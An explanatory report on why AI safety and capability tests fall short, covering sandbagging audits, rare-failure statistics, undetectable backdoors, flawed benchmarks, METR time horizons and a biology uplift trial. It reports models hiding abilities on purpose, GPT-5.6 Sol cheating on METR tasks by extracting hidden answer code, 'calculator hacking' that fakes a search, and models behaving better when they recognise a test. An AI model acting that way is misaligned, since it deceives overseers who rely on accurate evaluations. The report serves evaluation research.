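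Reinforcement learning can be used when nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In tests on the locked model, it recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics because few of the model's starting answers were correct, which left little to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), used password-locked models alongside "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the model's internal processing instead of teaching it to give weaker answers. Niyigaba and colleagues later used both kinds to compare methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of each model, the base version and one further trained to follow instructions:

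| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

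No method was best on all four models. Prompts did far better than full fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which is surprising given the results of Greenblatt and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on few examples and used multiple-choice benchmarks, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples.

Niyigaba and colleagues developed the method in the last row, which trains only some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text. They selected the heads whose activity became less connected with that of related heads when the model underperformed. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which many testers don't have.

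*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned the exercise into a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other had to find those two. Prompting misled the searchers because one of the two, Cedar, improved less with different prompts than some models with nothing to hide. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but it also failed to help the search and made scores on most tasks worse.

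Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test fully recovered the hidden ability in both models. But the searchers ran out of time to set this up for hacking tasks, the only tasks on which the other model, Oak, was hiding an ability. Training Oak on other tasks didn't help, and they classified it as harmless. The researchers confirmed only after the game that a hacking example would have worked.

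The most reliable method in this experiment therefore needs a correct example of the task. Testers can usually find one for an exam question, but not for an ability that exceeds human expertise. Taylor and colleagues also warn that artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than ones a model comes to hide on its own, which is a form of deliberate underperformance.

### When a test cannot rule a capability out

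*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, and one option is to act as though it has the capability.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution. A model meets that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the level above High in cybersecurity, called Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and in September it formally classified the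 model as Critical.

This approach protects the public while the evidence is incomplete, but it also restricts some legitimate users. Its weakness is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. A developer could use the phrase whether it thinks the chance of a dangerous capability is 5% or 90%. If no test could ever rule out such a capability, developers would eventually have to put every model in the highest category, and the categories would stop being useful.

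A developer can conclude that a model is below a threshold if the model still falls short after the developer has tried to draw out more than any likely attacker could. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and used OpenAI's own best training methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

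That is stronger evidence than a low score on the release version, but it still depends on OpenAI having found better methods than attackers will. This assumption is reasonable for the month of release but becomes less safe over time, because methods improve and OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### When elicitation overstates the danger

Testers who work this hard may get much more out of a model than an ordinary person misusing it would. Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of their biology training material, yet OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. The testers' skill could therefore make a model look more dangerous in a novice's hands than it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count such overestimates as false positives in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models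 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They argue that giving evaluators more time and information would reduce both false positives and false negatives.

Feedback during a test can have a similar effect. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. Someone attacking a computer may get comparable feedback, because the intrusion either works or doesn't, but someone doing laboratory work may wait days to learn that a step has failed and may not know why.

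Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every time. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so the models could win by repeating the game they had seen. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 percentage points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. A tester who attributed the whole increase from training to hidden ability would have overestimated that ability almost threefold.

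McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of computing budgets. Scores at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do, and scores at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do. The price of tokens is falling, so a result that overstates what an ordinary misuser could achieve this year may become accurate once such a person can afford the same computing budget.

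## Rare failures and the limits of sampling

Testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour, however well they draw it out. A developer might run a few thousand test conversations before releasing a model that is then used in millions of conversations every day. If none of the tests goes wrong, the failure rate is probably low, but even a low rate can mean many failures a day at that scale.

### What a clean run proves

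Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that n test conversations show no failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate they can't reject therefore satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

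p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. For small medical trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 patients it is 9.5%, compared with 10% from the rule of three.

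After 1,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would cause 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
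| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Even a model that meets this target could easily fail during the test. If its true failure rate were one in 5 million, it would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total.

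The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 50 of the 1,000 clean conversations involved a user in a mental health crisis, the upper bound on the failure rate for those users is about 6%.

A trial can also appear free of failures because the method for spotting them missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. AI testers often use another model to grade the answers. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

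### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of real use. Suppose they resemble 95% of real use but include nothing like the other 5%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be up to 0.3% in the part the tests covered and up to 100% in the rest. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then about 5.3%.

Testers also choose difficult prompts, which can make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, used real ChatGPT conversations to get a more representative sample. The researchers removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,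 and the researchers compared how often each occurred with its rate after release.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least 1.5-fold between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model.

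The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated and real computing environments.

People's use of models also changes over time. When the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even a realistic sample can be too small. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

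### When trials are not independent

Suppose a tester reaches 1,000 trials by asking 20 questions 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the question, the tester really has only 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%, not 0.3%. For cases in between, statisticians replace n with a smaller number:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the tester's 1,000 trials give only as much information as about 39 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 7%.

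A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials of repeated treatments in children and faced the same problem. It calculated the upper bound for ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, which AI testers could do too.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

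An automated judge classified these answers, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. But when the same judge classified answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful ones for only 17.9% of requests, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

The wording of a request also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst rewording, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. A tester could have repeated the original request thousands of times without seeing a failure.

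### Attackers don't sample at random

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a model's average failure rate, but attackers look for the inputs on which it fails most. If one prompt in a billion gets a model to give instructions for a weapon, 10 million random uses a day would include such a prompt about once every 100 days. An attacker who finds one can use it as often as they like, or publish it. A prompt that works only some of the time will also succeed if the attacker tries it enough times.

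*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that attacks and accidental changes in use can make rare failures much more common. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note that red-teaming can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use.

Red-teaming can also overstate or understate risk. It may find a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, or miss a common one because the red team tried the wrong kind of input. If 1,000 attempts to break a model fail, testers can't conclude that the next attacker has less than a 0.3% chance of success, because that attacker may use a method the red team didn't try.

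### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from each trial if they make failures more common and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. If an answer has a 1 in 10 chance of coming from the unsafe version and a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming from the original, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

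To study rare failures, Eshra and colleagues ran a set of prompts, kept the ones with the most severe results, generated similar prompts and repeated the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach a one-in-a-million event. The method needs access only to a model's inputs and outputs. However, they studied excessively long and repetitive answers to artificial prompts, and they caution that their probabilities are not estimates for real use.

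*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing its answers, shifting computing power to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare failure.

### Forecasting from the worst results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that would appear only with far more queries than a test contains. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer will show a particular behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.01% will almost certainly pass a test of one answer, as will a query with a probability of 0.0001%, but the first is 100 times as likely to fail.

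The worst query in a large set is usually worse than the worst in a small one. To estimate how much worse, the researchers converted each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find a score that high. The points lay roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extended to forecast the worst result among many more queries.

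This means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
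|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this invented example, a test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the harmful behaviour, but the worst of a million queries would produce it about once in every 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A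 factor of ten is still a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1% the actual risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

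The forecasts also depend on only ten results, so another test set could produce a different fitted line. They rest on the assumptions that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers won't adapt. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts across at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million daily uses is a ten-thousandfold increase.

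The method could also miss a failure with a separate cause. If a model behaves well except when a prompt contains a particular string of characters, the ten worst results in a test without that string will contain no evidence of the problem.

### Planted flaws that tests can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model's output, that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs will find. The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

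The company can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision only if the signature is valid.

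The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the backdoor. Even 3 million tests would give the same answers as a model without the backdoor. The rule of three would still be correct, because the backdoor would practically never affect a random application. The danger comes from people who have the secret key and can trigger the backdoor deliberately.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that someone deliberately planted the backdoor and kept the key.

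A tester who can see the model's full workings might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They also designed backdoors that are undetectable to someone with the weights and training data, but only for two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. These results don't rule out finding backdoors in foundation models by inspecting their internals. This is one reason Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want external evaluators to have deeper access.

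The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary flaws are undetectable. The planted flaw is hard to find because triggering it requires a secret key. A flaw that arises by accident in training has no such key, and there is no general reason finding it should be as hard as forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their backdoors with naturally occurring adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that make a model give the wrong answer), which anyone could potentially find and exploit. Some accidental flaws may still be very hard to find, but the theorem doesn't show which ones.

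Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger from a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could require proof that the company trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest company could use them to hide a backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. Further training may not help, because the company can build the model so that standard training methods leave it unchanged.

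## Benchmarks and human trials that measure too little or too late

Repeating a test makes its result more precise, but it doesn't help if the test is poor. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, may be too easy to show how capable the best models are. It may also contain wrong answers or problems the models saw in training. Even a well-made benchmark may not measure the danger people are worried about.

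### How METR's time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

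METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then gives the model six tries at each task and fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write such a curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

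Here P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 2.5-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Repeating those five tasks adds little information, because a model often gets the same result each time. For example, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon on every attempt and never solved another third.

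To keep its task suite ahead of the models' abilities, METR increased the number of tasks that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 in its January 2026 update. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

Longer tasks solve the problem only briefly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of the horizon at four months, so doubling the length of the longest tasks gives METR about four more months. Those tasks are also slow and expensive to prepare. To time three successful expert attempts at a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for at least 120 hours of work, plus the time spent on any failed attempts.

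In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### One model with three scores

Cheating can make a time horizon even less certain. In June tests, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

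METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so the result is too low if Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

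Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mainly when honest work was failing, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

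Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for abilities it has not shown. A model that finds the answer to a week-long programming task in a badly protected file has not shown that it can do a week of programming. It may have shown some skill at hacking, which would matter to someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks, so how best to treat these runs depends partly on the threat model.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. That was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability, which tests of new models are partly meant to detect.

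### Benchmarks that fill up or contain errors

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. Within about 14 months, a test that had been almost too hard for the best models had become almost useless for comparing them.

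The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50, while Astra was tested on a corrected version from June 2026 with 43. Removing seven problems could alone raise a score of 5% to about 6% at most. Corrections to the remaining problems could have made a bigger difference, because Epoch may have marked some of an early model's right answers as wrong. Most of the rise is probably real progress, but calculating exactly how much would require scoring the early models on the new set.

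Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers.

OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs. In February 2026, it audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who fixed all 500 bugs correctly but failed the tests for those 82 would score about 84%.

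OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model that has memorized the published fix can reproduce details that a faulty test requires but that are missing from the question. Very high scores on this benchmark may therefore be partly due to memorization.

Faulty tests lower a model's score, and leaked answers raise it. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound. When the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, errors that lower the score are the bigger concern, because a developer may conclude that a model is below a threshold it has already crossed.

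### When a test measures something else

Even a benchmark with no errors may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things they can't observe directly, such as personality. A model's "reasoning" and "ability to help make a weapon" can't be observed directly either.

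One check is for content validity, meaning that the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. A multiple-choice exam about viruses could cover the theory thoroughly but leave out the practical skill of keeping cells alive. Another check is for criterion validity, meaning that scores correlate with an outcome outside the test. An employer can check an aptitude test by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work.

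Researchers can also compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same ability give related results, and discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities can be told apart. A simple model of this kind splits each score into two parts:

score = λ × ability + error

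The ability is the same for every test that measures it, λ is how strongly a particular test reflects it, and the error is specific to that test. If four mathematics benchmarks rank models similarly, they probably measure a common underlying ability. But agreement can be misleading when benchmarks share a weakness. Four written exams about laboratory work could rank models similarly and all fail to predict results in the laboratory.

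Coding benchmarks have a known weakness: nearly all their tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. Even by the strictest count, Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

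In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He calculates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizons would be about three to four times as long as the real-task ones. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates from Epoch's general index of capabilities, not direct measurements by METR.

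Two other tests fit his argument. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch's Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

These findings are reassuring about only some risks. A model that can't choose a good research project may be far from automating AI research. But an attacker who wants to break into a server has a clear goal and quickly learns whether an attempt has worked, so coding benchmarks may be a better guide to the risk of such attacks than to performance in ordinary office work.

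### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to watch people try a safe version of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial whose results most forecasters had found slightly reassuring. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

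Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the companies' safety classifiers were switched off.

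The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results tended to favour the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the group with AI finished about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across four of the tasks. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

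The trial was too small for its success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% to show that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had, by their calculation, only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with a one-sided 5% test would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

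The trial also measured how much AI helped the average novice, while a threat model may concern an unusually able or determined one. Participants could not study the subject outside the sessions. Many also struggled to get good answers from the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse. Someone with better prompting skills or more time might have benefited more. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

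The trial also does not show that the models were dangerous. The estimate of 1.42 is compatible with no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a complete project. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, so success by someone with AI does not prove that the AI made it possible.

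The trial most clearly raises a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had matched top virologists on a written test of laboratory problems, yet the people who could use it found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A novice may waste a week on a wrong answer because they lack an expert's ability to spot it and ask a better question.

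The result also arrived late. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, but Hong and colleagues didn't publish it until 18 February 2026. Most of the models had been available since before the trial began in June, so they were nearly eight months old or older at publication. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. Two days after publication, METR added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to its chart of time horizons. A government that relied on the trial in 2026 would have been using evidence on models that companies had already replaced.

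### Why tests of danger are harder to build

Epoch could correct FrontierMath because mathematicians can check its answers, and programmers can inspect SWE-bench because its problems are public. A test about making weapons lacks both advantages. Publishing its questions and answers could help an attacker, and the next model could be trained on them. Secrecy reduces both risks but leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in their trial, but they still had an advisory board, which included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, assess the risks of publication and authorise it.

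Few people have the knowledge to write or check these tests. METR can hire software engineers with several years of experience to time its tasks, but far fewer people have worked with the most dangerous viruses, and some of them can't discuss what they know. If the same small group writes the questions, supplies the answers and sets the human score for comparison, its members may all be wrong about which steps are difficult. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still expected novices to find the work much easier than they did.

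The biggest difficulty is the lack of ground truth, meaning a known correct result to compare the test with. Testers can run a program to see whether it works, but they can't responsibly make a biological weapon to find out whether a model's instructions are right. They have to use a substitute, such as written questions or a harmless virus, and then judge how well the results carry over to real weapons. They can't establish criterion validity in the usual way, because that would require observing the disaster they are trying to prevent. In tests of a model's propensities, the model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

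### What imperfect tests can still show

Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test with the wrong scale can still reveal a trend. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 2 hours and another, released eight months later, has one of 8 hours. The horizon has doubled twice, or once every four months. If METR's human times are all too short by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are 4.6 and 18.4 hours, but the doubling time is still four months.

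*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in human task times affect METR's results. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for those failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10% in these tests.

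The reply holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If the first model's horizon of 2 hours were correct but the second model's were really 16 hours, the horizon would have doubled three times in eight months instead of twice.

Time horizons can grow steadily even if ability does not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in how hard they were for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has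 this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

Trends may also differ between subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check, and much laboratory work is of that kind.

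Rankings are usually more robust than exact scores, but they can also depend on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Mythos when METR counts cheating as failure. Sol's estimate is far above both if cheating counts as success.

Developers also need more than a ranking to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. They can see from a trend that a model will probably reach a dangerous level soon, which gives them time to prepare safeguards and build a harder test. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, they can't determine which side of the threshold a particular model is on.

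## Models that act differently when they are being tested

A test of a model's propensities is useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it would in real use. Many models can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The term also covers mentioning the test in the reasoning or answer, and behaving differently because of it. Only a change in behaviour makes the result misleading, so a model can recognise every test and still produce accurate results.

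Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations and recognises 80% of tests. If recognition makes no difference, 1,000 test conversations will contain about 100 cases of misbehaviour, matching the true rate. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, they will contain only about 20, all from the 200 conversations it took to be real. Discarding every conversation in which the model mentions a test may barely correct the estimate. If the model mentions a test in only 50 conversations, 20 cases remain among the other 950, and the measured rate rises from 2% to 2.1%.

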